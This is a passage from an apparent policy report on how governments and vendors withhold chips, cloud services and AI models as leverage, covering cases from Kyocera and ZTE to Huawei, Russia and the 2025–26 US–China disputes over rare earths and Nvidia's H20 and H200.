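| Updates | Chips keep running, with unrepaired security flaws and poor support for new models | Months |
| Repairs and spare parts | Failed chips and servers stay broken | Gradually, over years |

The software in the second row varies widely in how much it depends on the supplier. A data center can run Nvidia's CUDA platform without a connection to the company. But Nvidia's software for dividing a GPU among several virtual machines must get a licence from a server, and it reduces performance if it can't. Customers can host that server themselves, but they still need valid licences.

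Data from Meta give a rough idea of how quickly a cluster would lose chips without repairs. In 2024 the company reported 220 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. If each fault had permanently destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. Many such faults disappear after a restart, so the true loss would be smaller. But networking equipment, power supplies and cooling also fail, and a missing part for any of these can idle many working chips.

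### Three service cut-offs

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds about 49%. Within days, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, whose staff lost access to their email. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from products under fully paid licences. It said Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European law, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them, and said it was in discussions with the EU about keeping them running.

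The Nayara case shows that a government can cause a cut-off even if it has no authority over the customer or the vendor's headquarters. Microsoft is American and Nayara is Indian, but Microsoft does enough business in Europe to worry about European sanctions. The case also shows that a customer can sometimes get a cut-off reversed quickly if the vendor has business to protect in the customer's country.

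The facts are less clear in the case of the International Criminal Court. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. By both accounts, Khan lost his email and the court as a whole kept its service. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court took the final step, and how much choice the court had. Later that year the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source product.

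Vendors also cut off customers without a government order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Of the three cases, this one most resembles a cut-off of AI compute, and it affected a close US ally. The Israeli military reportedly had enough warning to move the recordings elsewhere before the services stopped, so it kept them even though it did not own the servers.

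### Location verification and kill switches

None of these measures can turn off a chip in somebody else's building. That would require a mechanism in the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. Other industries have such mechanisms. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol but found that somebody had locked it remotely.

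American lawmakers have concentrated on a more modest tool, which would find out where a chip is. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look much closer unless somebody extracts the chip's key. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that someone has smuggled it.

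Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. It would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting six months after the bill became law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The bill does not require remote disabling, though it would have the Commerce Department study further mechanisms. Congress had not passed it by early 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who supports location checks, had earlier proposed also preventing unlicensed chips from starting up.

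China treated tracking and remote shutdown as one threat. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. The regulator cited American calls for tracking functions and said that US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either. The regulator may have been worried about security or wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the summons served both purposes.

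Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in a post a few days later that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that any such control would be a single weak point that hackers or hostile governments could exploit. He accepted optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional monitoring software that customers could install to estimate a chip's location.

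Supporters of location checks reply that the alternative is often a ban. If BIS could confirm that chips in Malaysia had stayed there, it would have less reason to demand a licence for every shipment. This argument is reasonable for location checks but much weaker for a switch that disables the chips, because the buyer would have to trust every future American government not to use it for another purpose.

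The design of a disabling mechanism would matter a great deal to a dependent country. If it relied on a shutdown command, the owner could disconnect the data center from the internet and keep working. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, 2024) discusses another design, in which the chip needs an operating licence that it must renew periodically. The chip stops working if the licence isn't renewed, so disconnecting it doesn't help. With 90-day licences, a supplier could disable all of a country's chips of this kind within three months by refusing to renew them, whereas ordinary chips would keep working for years after a ban.

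Outsiders cannot fully check Nvidia's denial, because the firmware is proprietary and only Nvidia can sign new versions. A signed update would also be the natural way to add a shutdown mechanism later. An owner could refuse the update, but would then go without security fixes. There is no public evidence that anyone can remotely disable Nvidia's AI chips today, and the company would lose much of its foreign business if somebody found that it could.

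### Cutting off the model instead of the chip

A government can also cut off access to AI without shutting down any chips. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity* that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The models became available again on July 1, after 19 days.

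Washington issued the directive reportedly because the models could find and exploit software flaws, and there is no sign that it wanted a concession from its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski nevertheless see the episode as proof that the risk of depending on foreign models is no longer theoretical. This seems right for the affected users. A halt in chip shipments would have left their existing services running, while the directive ended those services at once, wherever the chips were and whoever owned them. Users of open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, kept their access.

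The directive also deprived American customers of the models, which made a long cut-off unlikely. If AI companies learn to verify their users' nationality, a government could cut off only foreigners, and the threat would be more credible because carrying it out would do less harm at home.

The November rule removed the category for AI model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had added to the control list. The removal probably does not prevent another such directive, because BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2022.

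## What happened when chips were withheld in disputes before 2025?

In recent years the United States has withheld chips more often than any other country, but in the 1980s American officials worried that Japan would withhold chips from them. Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips and were the only source of some materials and equipment. The disputes of that period and four later ones, involving ZTE, South Korea, Huawei and Russia, provide most of the public evidence on the effects of a cut-off.

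### Kyocera and the Tomahawk missile

The Japanese company Kyocera led the world market for ceramic packages, the sealed housings that protect a chip and connect it to a circuit board. Nearly every American weapon with electronics contained them. In the 1980s, Japan's trade ministry made Kyocera withhold ceramic technology from the Tomahawk cruise missile program, but apparently demanded nothing from the United States.

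Any lasting harm from the refusal is hard to find. The US Navy fired almost 300 Tomahawks at Iraq in 1991, so the refusal did not stop the program, though it may have raised the cost or delayed an improvement. The evidence for this case comes largely from Moran's brief account.

Other sources describe milder problems with Kyocera. According to Tech Monitor, a Pentagon advisory board found in 1987 that 171 of the 195 custom chips used by the National Security Agency needed Kyocera packages. Kyocera had once discontinued the package for a crucial component without notice. That may have been an ordinary business decision, but it left the customer without a supplier. The National Research Council's *Maximizing U.S. Interests in Science and Technology Relations with Japan* (1995) reports that Kyocera was sometimes reluctant to acknowledge how many of its packages went to foreign militaries, because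 many Japanese people thought badly of defense suppliers. Japan reportedly assured the Pentagon that it would not cut off the supply.

The American government did little to reduce its dependence. In 1992 two American manufacturers asked for protection on national security grounds, and the Commerce Department supported them. The Los Angeles Times' *White House Rejects Protection for U.S. Makers of Key Chip Parts* (1993) reports that the Pentagon opposed the request, even though Japanese companies supplied nearly 90% of its chip packages. Kenneth Flamm, a senior defense official, argued that American factories, especially IBM's, had enough unused capacity to start production quickly in an emergency. The Pentagon would probably have supported the request if the Tomahawk dispute had badly hurt it.

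### American companies and Japanese equipment

American chip and computer companies complained that Japanese suppliers kept their best products for Japanese customers. Senator Lloyd Bentsen asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to investigate. For *U.S. Business Access to Certain Foreign State-of-the-Art Technology* (1991), GAO interviewed 59 companies and two government laboratories, 52 of which bought advanced foreign products.

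Twenty-two of these buyers described 59 cases in which a Japanese supplier refused to sell them a product, or delayed it by more than six months, while selling it to other Japanese companies. In 17 cases the product came six months to two years late. In the other 42 the buyer never received it or was still waiting. Nineteen of the 52 buyers reported no problems.

One American company ordered an advanced stepper in 1988 and waited 19 months. The supplier said it first had to finish testing the machine in Japan and set up servicing in the United States. But the American company's Japanese joint-venture partner had bought four of the same model that year without delay. By the time the stepper arrived, Japanese chipmakers could buy newer models.

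Companies that needed Japanese displays reported some of the worst losses. One small computer maker said it had lost about $66 million in orders and was "essentially out of business" because it could not get suitable screens. Buyers of chipmaking equipment could often get a machine elsewhere, though usually a worse one.

The suppliers made no political demands. Seven of the 61 companies and laboratories said that a Japanese supplier had pressed them to buy other products or license their technology. Most of these incidents happened during a shortage of memory chips in 1987 and 1988, when American suppliers did the same.

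There is fairly good evidence of the delays but only weak evidence that anyone planned them. Most of the companies gave GAO no documents, and they asked it not to discuss their complaints with the suppliers, so it could not verify much of what they said. The companies also competed with the industry they were complaining about. All six Japanese suppliers that GAO interviewed denied refusing American orders.

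However, at a trade show in Japan in October 1990, some suppliers had told visitors from SEMATECH, an American research consortium, that 21 of their new products were not available in the United States. Nine would go on sale there 6 to 18 months later, and six might never be sold there. This supports the buyers' account of the delays, but a supplier might serve nearby customers first simply because it is easier.

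Most of the American companies did not think the practice was illegal, and they wanted a stronger domestic industry more than retaliation. The problem faded in the 1990s as American chipmakers regained market share and ASML became another source of lithography machines.

### ZTE in 2018

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, stopped most of its business within a month of losing its American suppliers. It had settled with the US government in 2017 over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea, and had promised to discipline the employees responsible. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that ZTE had lied about disciplining them and, according to Bloomberg News' *China's ZTE ceases major operations after U.S. trade ban* (2018), had rewarded them instead.

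On April 15, 2018, BIS activated a denial order against ZTE, which banned supplying the company with anything covered by US export rules. The order was due to last almost seven years. ZTE lost its processors from Qualcomm and optical parts from Lumentum. The order also covered common off-the-shelf components and commercial software, as the law firm Wiley explains in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). It also restricted repairs to ZTE's non-American equipment if the repairer used American parts or tools, according to the law firm Steptoe.

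Twenty-four days later, on May 9, ZTE announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Chan, 2018, *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban*). Unlike a data center, a manufacturer needs new chips for every product it ships, so it can run out in weeks. ZTE's case is therefore a better guide to what would happen to a company that builds AI servers than to one that uses them.

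BIS imposed the order as a punishment, and its demands became clear only in the negotiations that followed. ZTE asked for a suspension, and the Chinese government took up its case during wider trade talks. On May 13, President Trump announced he was working with Chinese President Xi Jinping to get the company back into business.

Under a settlement reached in June, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. It also had to accept a compliance team that reported to BIS. BIS lifted the order on July 13, after 89 days. Crowell & Moring's *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial Order* (2018) notes that ZTE had already paid $892 million under the earlier settlement, which brings the total to about $2.3 billion. The Commerce Department (2018) said the purpose was to "modify ZTE's behavior". For ten years, BIS could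 activate a new denial order if ZTE broke the rules again.

The ban quickly produced a large concession, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. ZTE could meet the demands with money and resignations, and it would probably have gone bankrupt if it had refused. Even so, it could not be certain that paying would save it, because the Senate voted in June to restore the ban and Congress dropped the idea only after BIS had lifted the order.

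### Japan and South Korea in 2019

On July 1, 2019, Japan announced tighter controls on exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Chipmakers etch and clean wafers with hydrogen fluoride and print circuit patterns with photoresist. Display makers use fluorinated polyimide in flexible screens. Japanese exporters had been able to make many shipments under one bulk licence, but from July 4 they needed a separate licence for each contract. Kim (2024) points out that the government could legally have refused every licence.

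Japan made no public demand. Its trade ministry said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the chemicals, which also have military uses. News reports mostly described the controls as retaliation for 2018 rulings by South Korea's Supreme Court that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labor during the Second World War.

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell almost immediately. They were 479 tons in July, 83.7% less than in June (The Japan Times, 2019). A single month's drop could have other causes, such as customers having placed orders early. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) uses statistical comparisons to separate the effect of the controls from other changes in trade. The table gives its results and Japan's share of South Korea's imports by value in the year before the dispute.

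| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Estimated effect on Japanese exports to South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | Down 96.8% |
| Photoresist | 88% | No large decline |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | No large decline |

An earlier version of the study estimated the fall in hydrogen fluoride at 87.9%, so the figure depends on the method. The import shares probably understate South Korea's dependence, because customs categories combine the very pure grades that chipmakers need with ordinary ones.

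South Korea depended most on Japan for photoresist, but trade in it barely suffered. Japan approved exports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and in December 2019 it allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist. For liquid hydrogen fluoride, it demanded the kind of paperwork it required for countries under UN arms embargoes, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. It didn't issue the first licence until November 2019. The difference may support the official explanation, since hydrogen fluoride can be used to make chemical weapons. But Japan may also have wanted to avoid a photoresist ban because it would have hurt its own companies and the world's supply of memory chips.

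South Korean companies found other sources before the shortage did much harm. They bought more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan and more photoresist from Belgium. The government announced 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) of investment over seven years in domestic production of these and other strategic goods. South Korea's Soulbrain and Ram Technology began to replace Japanese suppliers of hydrogen fluoride. A year after the controls began, monthly imports of the chemical from Japan had fallen from $5.29 million to $680,000, according to Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game*.

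These sums are tiny beside South Korea's chip exports, which were worth more than $90 billion in 2019. A cheap input is affordable to replace even when it is essential. South Korean chipmakers could pay several times the old price for hydrogen fluoride without much effect on their costs.

Some of the new supply may still have been Japanese. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose while South Korea was buying more of it from the United States, so Makioka and Zhang suspect that some Japanese hydrogen fluoride reached the same customers that way. Japanese companies also increased production at their plants in South Korea.

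The study also finds signs of wider harm. After the controls began, South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 54.7% from the Netherlands and 72.6% from Germany. The study suggests this was because chipmakers had less use for new machines if they might not get the chemicals to run them. That seems possible, but memory prices had collapsed in 2019 and chipmakers were already cutting investment, so the controls may explain only part of the fall.

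Japanese suppliers suffered too. Stella Chemifa, a major producer of hydrogen fluoride, reported that its quarterly sales had fallen 21% and its operating profit 88%. By 2022 South Korea's effort to replace Japanese materials had slowed and its imports from Japan were rising again, according to Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*, which relays a report in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*.

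Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, soon after South Korea offered to pay the forced labor victims from its own fund. The offer was roughly what Japan had wanted, but it came from a new president who had campaigned on better relations with Tokyo. The chemical shortage had ended long before, so it probably had little to do with South Korea's decision to make the offer.

### Huawei after 2020

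Huawei lost its chip supply in two steps. In May 2019 BIS put the company on the Entity List, which stopped many American sales to it. TSMC could still make processors that Huawei had designed, because they had little American content. In May 2020 BIS introduced a foreign direct product rule for Huawei, which covered chips that a foundry made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. In August BIS extended the rule to almost any advanced chip the company might buy.

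TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May 2020 and made its last deliveries in September. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but other customers soon took over the capacity Huawei had used.

The United States mainly wanted to limit what Huawei could do. Officials regarded the company as a security threat, especially in 5G networks, and did not offer to restore its chip supply in return for a particular change. President Trump made this aim less clear in 2019 by suggesting that Huawei might be part of a trade deal.

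Huawei had prepared for a cut-off. Its inventories rose by 73% in 2019, to 167 billion yuan (about $24 billion), and it rushed more orders through TSMC during the 120 days that the new rule allowed for chips already in production. These stocks delayed the damage by several months. Huawei was briefly the world's largest smartphone maker in mid-2020 and shipped about 190 million phones that year. In 2021 it shipped about 35 million, and its total revenue fell by 29%.

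The loss of TSMC was only one cause of that collapse. Google had stopped providing its apps for new Huawei phones in 2019, which hurt sales outside China. Huawei also sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, partly so that Honor could buy chips again. Huawei's revenue from telephone companies fell by only about 7% in 2021. Network equipment needs far fewer advanced chips than phones do, so Huawei could make its chip stock last longer in that business.

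Huawei then turned to SMIC, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2020. SMIC could not buy EUV machines, but it made 7-nanometre chips with older equipment. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, almost three years after TSMC's last delivery. By then, TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips for Apple. Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024, slightly below its 2020 peak.

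Part of Huawei's supply of AI chips still came from TSMC. In 2024 TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend processors and found a die that TSMC had made. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had apparently ordered dies that ended up with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, but by then an estimated two million or more dies had reached Huawei. Some of Huawei's progress in AI chips therefore came from poor enforcement of export controls, as well as from SMIC's improvement.

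The ban kept Huawei out of the high end of the phone market for about three years and left its chips several years behind TSMC's. It also gave SMIC a large, technically skilled customer that had to accept high costs and low yields. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry, so it is hard to say how much the ban sped up SMIC's progress to 7 nanometres.

### Russia after 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others restricted Russia's supply of chips. TSMC stopped making the Baikal and Elbrus processors, which Russian companies had designed to reduce their dependence on Intel. Intel, AMD and Nvidia stopped selling to Russia within weeks. The governments wanted Russia to end the war, but American officials described the chip controls mainly as a way to weaken its military industry.

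Having its own chip designs did little to protect Russia, because no Russian foundry could replace TSMC. The country's best plants worked at about 90 nanometres, while the newest Elbrus processor used a 16-nanometre process.

Chip imports fell sharply in the spring of 2022, then recovered within months as traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates bought chips and resold them to Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of goods important for the war were only about 10% lower in most of 2023 than before the sanctions. That figure measures spending, so higher prices make the recovery look stronger than it was. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers. If prices had risen that much for everything in the Kyiv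 figures, the quantity Russia received would have been:

0.90 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 0.48

That is about half the old amount. The two estimates cover different goods and years, so this is only an illustration.

Russia could keep making missiles under these conditions because a missile needs a modest number of mostly ordinary chips, and a government at war will pay almost any price for them. A smuggler can carry thousands of these chips in a suitcase. Training AI models, however, takes thousands of expensive processors in heavy servers, which are harder to hide and maintain.

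Some of those servers got through anyway. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight Nvidia H100s. If all of them did, the shipments added:

1,111 × 8 ≈ 8,900 H100e

Russia's fastest publicly known supercomputer before the war, Yandex's Chervonenkis, had 1,592 A100 chips, or about 500 H100e. One trader may have delivered 8,900 H100e in five months, nearly 18 times as much, though this was only about 0.1% of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2024. The price was about $270,000 per server, not far above normal.

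Russia's total AI compute is unknown, because owners of smuggled chips have reason to hide them. The head of Sberbank, the country's largest bank and a leading AI developer, acknowledged in 2023 that GPUs were the hardest hardware to replace. Some Russian companies have coped by adapting open Chinese models, which takes much less compute than training their own. At the end of 2024, the war was continuing and the chip controls were still in force.

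### Concessions and denial compared

The table groups the cases by the supplier's apparent aim. Japan's aim in 2019 is the least certain, since officially it wanted only better export management.

| Aim | Case | First serious effect | Main response | Result by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | ZTE, 2018 | Operations stopped in under a month | Negotiated and paid | Supply restored after 89 days |
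| Concession, probably | South Korea, 2019 | Hydrogen fluoride imports fell within a month; no major loss of chip production | New suppliers and domestic production | Controls lifted in 2023 after a new government's offer |
| Denial | Huawei, 2020 | Phone sales collapsed within about a year | Stockpiles, then SMIC | Partial recovery after three years |
| Denial | Russia, 2022 | Imports fell within weeks | Resellers, at higher prices | Arms production continued; AI compute stayed small |
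| Disapproval | Kyocera, 1980s | Unclear | Little change | Missile program continued |
| Commercial advantage, if deliberate | Japanese equipment, to 1991 | Delays of six months to two years | Waiting, or worse machines from elsewhere | Faded in the 1990s |

ZTE is the only target that clearly gave in because of the cut-off. South Korea could have satisfied Japan only by working around a ruling by its own Supreme Court, which is much harder for a government than paying a fine is for a company. Huawei and Russia had no clear offer to accept, so they focused on finding other supplies.

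Six cases are too few to establish how often withholding works, and they are probably not typical, because a threat that succeeds in private leaves little public record. For example, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China expire in 2019 after months of lobbying by American officials. The public learned of the lobbying only because journalists reported it. ZTE's suspended denial order may also have influenced the company for years without BIS having to use it.

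Few of the cases were about computing power itself, but one older dispute resembles the AI controls more closely. According to the National Research Council, which draws on Moran's work, the US government told IBM in the 1960s not to supply France with computer technology that could help it build its own nuclear force. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. By then it had also started a state program, the Plan Calcul, to build its own computer industry, but French companies never displaced IBM.

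## How have supply cuts been used as bargaining tools since 2025?

Since April 2025, the United States and China have each withheld something the other needed, then offered to restore it in exchange for a concession. The United States has restricted AI chips and chip-design software, while China has restricted rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, aircraft engines and chipmaking. In most disputes before 2025, only one side controlled the scarce goods, and the other had to manage without them.

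### Rare earths, the H20 and design software

The sequence began on April 2, 2025, when President Trump announced steep tariffs on most imports. Two days later, China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. It also banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities. The licence requirement applied to buyers in every country, so it also hurt European and Japanese carmakers.

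Five days later BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. BIS cited the risk that a Chinese supercomputer might use the chips and did not mention rare earths. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it could no longer use.

The two governments agreed in Geneva on May 12 to cut tariffs for 90 days, and China promised to suspend the other measures it had taken against the United States since April 2. American officials expected rare-earth licences to follow quickly. Chinese officials objected to May 13 guidance from BIS that warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American law. Each government soon accused the other of breaking the agreement.

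China's magnet exports fell to about 1,240 tons in May, 74% less than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it had too few magnets. In late May BIS told the three big vendors of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, that they needed licences to sell to China. It also restricted exports of ethane and of engine parts for Chinese airliners. Synopsys stopped selling to Chinese customers and withdrew its financial forecast.

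After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its licences, and BIS withdrew the software restrictions on July 2, less than six weeks after imposing them. Magnet exports recovered to about 6,150 tons in August. The software halt was too short to stop chip design in China, where engineers could generally keep using software they had already installed. It still did some lasting damage to the vendors. Synopsys reported in September that the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China, and Chinese chip designers had a new reason to try domestic software.

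In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip was part of the deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a negotiating chip. BIS had presented the licence requirement as a security measure three months earlier, so Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that other security controls were negotiable too.

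In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

### The affiliates rule and the one-year truce

The affiliates rule of September 30, 2025 restarted the dispute by extending the Entity List's restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries that BIS had never named. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by 245. That is a small number for such a broad rule, perhaps because many sellers would drop an affected customer instead of applying.

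China responded on October 9. It added five more rare earths to its list and announced its rule on foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths. It also placed new controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff and export controls on all "critical software" from November 1.

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side offered. China would suspend its October controls, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy 25 million tons of soybeans a year through 2028. It would also issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once, for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The United States would suspend the affiliates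 rule for a year and lower some tariffs by ten percentage points.

Much of this exchange restored the situation of early September, because each government gave up a restriction it had only recently created. The affiliates rule had been in force for about six weeks, and several of China's October controls had not yet taken effect.

The White House also announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its existing controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. But six months later, China was still tightly restricting some rare earths under the April 2025 rules, according to Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026). Carmakers and electronics companies were getting licences, while companies whose products might have military uses still faced delays.

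### Nexperia and the missing car parts

Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple components that typically cost a few cents or less. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the BIS Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule covered Nexperia as soon as it took effect.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself the power to block decisions by Nexperia's management. He said he feared the company would move technology and production out of Europe. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech, and gave an administrator control of nearly all Nexperia's shares. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would almost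 certainly have to replace Zhang to get an exemption from the coming rule. Karremans denied that he had acted under American pressure.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on October 4 by banning exports of certain finished components from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sends about 70% of its chips to China for packaging, so the ban cut off most of its supply. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada. A carmaker can't finish a $30,000 car without these parts, even though 500 of them at three cents each cost only $15. Carmakers could buy similar parts elsewhere but had to test and approve them first.

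The dispute became part of the Busan deal. According to the White House, China promised to take "appropriate measures" to restart trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants. China began exempting civilian orders in early November, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19.

The supply problem outlasted both government measures. In late October Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plant, saying the plant's managers had refused to pay for them. The court kept Zhang suspended and in February 2026 ordered an investigation of the company. The Dutch government could control the headquarters, but it had no substitute for the packaging plants in China. A government that took over an AI chip designer would have the same problem with packaging in Taiwan.

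### Taiwan's two-day restriction on South Africa

Taiwan made a much smaller attempt in the same month as the affiliates rule. South Africa, which recognises the government in Beijing, had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it to move from the capital, Pretoria, to Johannesburg. On September 23, 2025, Taiwan announced that exporters would need permission to send 47 types of goods, including many kinds of chips, to South Africa. The requirement was to start about two months later.

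Taiwan suspended the plan on September 25, saying that South Africa had asked for talks. The threat may have brought South Africa back to negotiations, but South Africa had not dropped its demand that the office move. South African officials pointed out that their country supplies platinum-group metals, such as palladium, to the chip industry.

The restriction would probably have done South Africa little harm, because most chips used there arrive inside phones, cars and servers assembled elsewhere. But Taiwan depends on its reputation as a reliable supplier, and a long dispute over the location of an office could have made larger customers nervous.

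### When the buyer refuses

The H20 deal failed because China discouraged companies from buying the chip. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia on July 31 over alleged backdoors, then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Lutnick had reportedly offended them by saying on television that the United States wanted to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. A 15 percent share of the October quarter's sales would be about $7.5 million, a trivial sum for the US government.

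On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% share. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance of the H20. A January 2026 BIS rule requires Nvidia to send these chips through the United States for testing. A new 25% tariff applies when they arrive, so the government can collect its share without taxing an export.

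That same month, Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. By mid-May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Asia Times reported that Nvidia had still not delivered any, because Beijing had urged companies to favour domestic chips. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

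The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. The total number of H200s BIS has licensed is not public, because the Commerce Department gave Congress its list of applications in confidence.

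An H200 counts as one H100e, so these deliveries added about 20,000 H100e. If China held 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, it had roughly 2 million H100e, and the deliveries increased its stock by about 1%. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought in about 33 times as much compute through 2025 as these deliveries did.

Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland and told them that they could use Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that Hong Kong lacks the electricity. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment might double that. The 180,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had not yet received would then need:

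180,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 250 megawatts

A few other Chinese companies expected similar shipments in August, but a large trade does not seem to have followed. In November Nvidia reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion. Its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data center processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Companies often leave uncertain sales out of forecasts, so this doesn't prove that deliveries have stopped.

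China's refusal makes sense if its leaders expect another cut-off whatever they concede. Every H200 a Chinese company buys is also a lost sale for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which need customers to improve their products. James (2026) argues in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the approvals came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. The policy leaves Chinese companies with less computing power, and some of them clearly wanted the chips. Beijing admitted a small batch, which gave its largest AI developers some help while keeping most demand for domestic suppliers.

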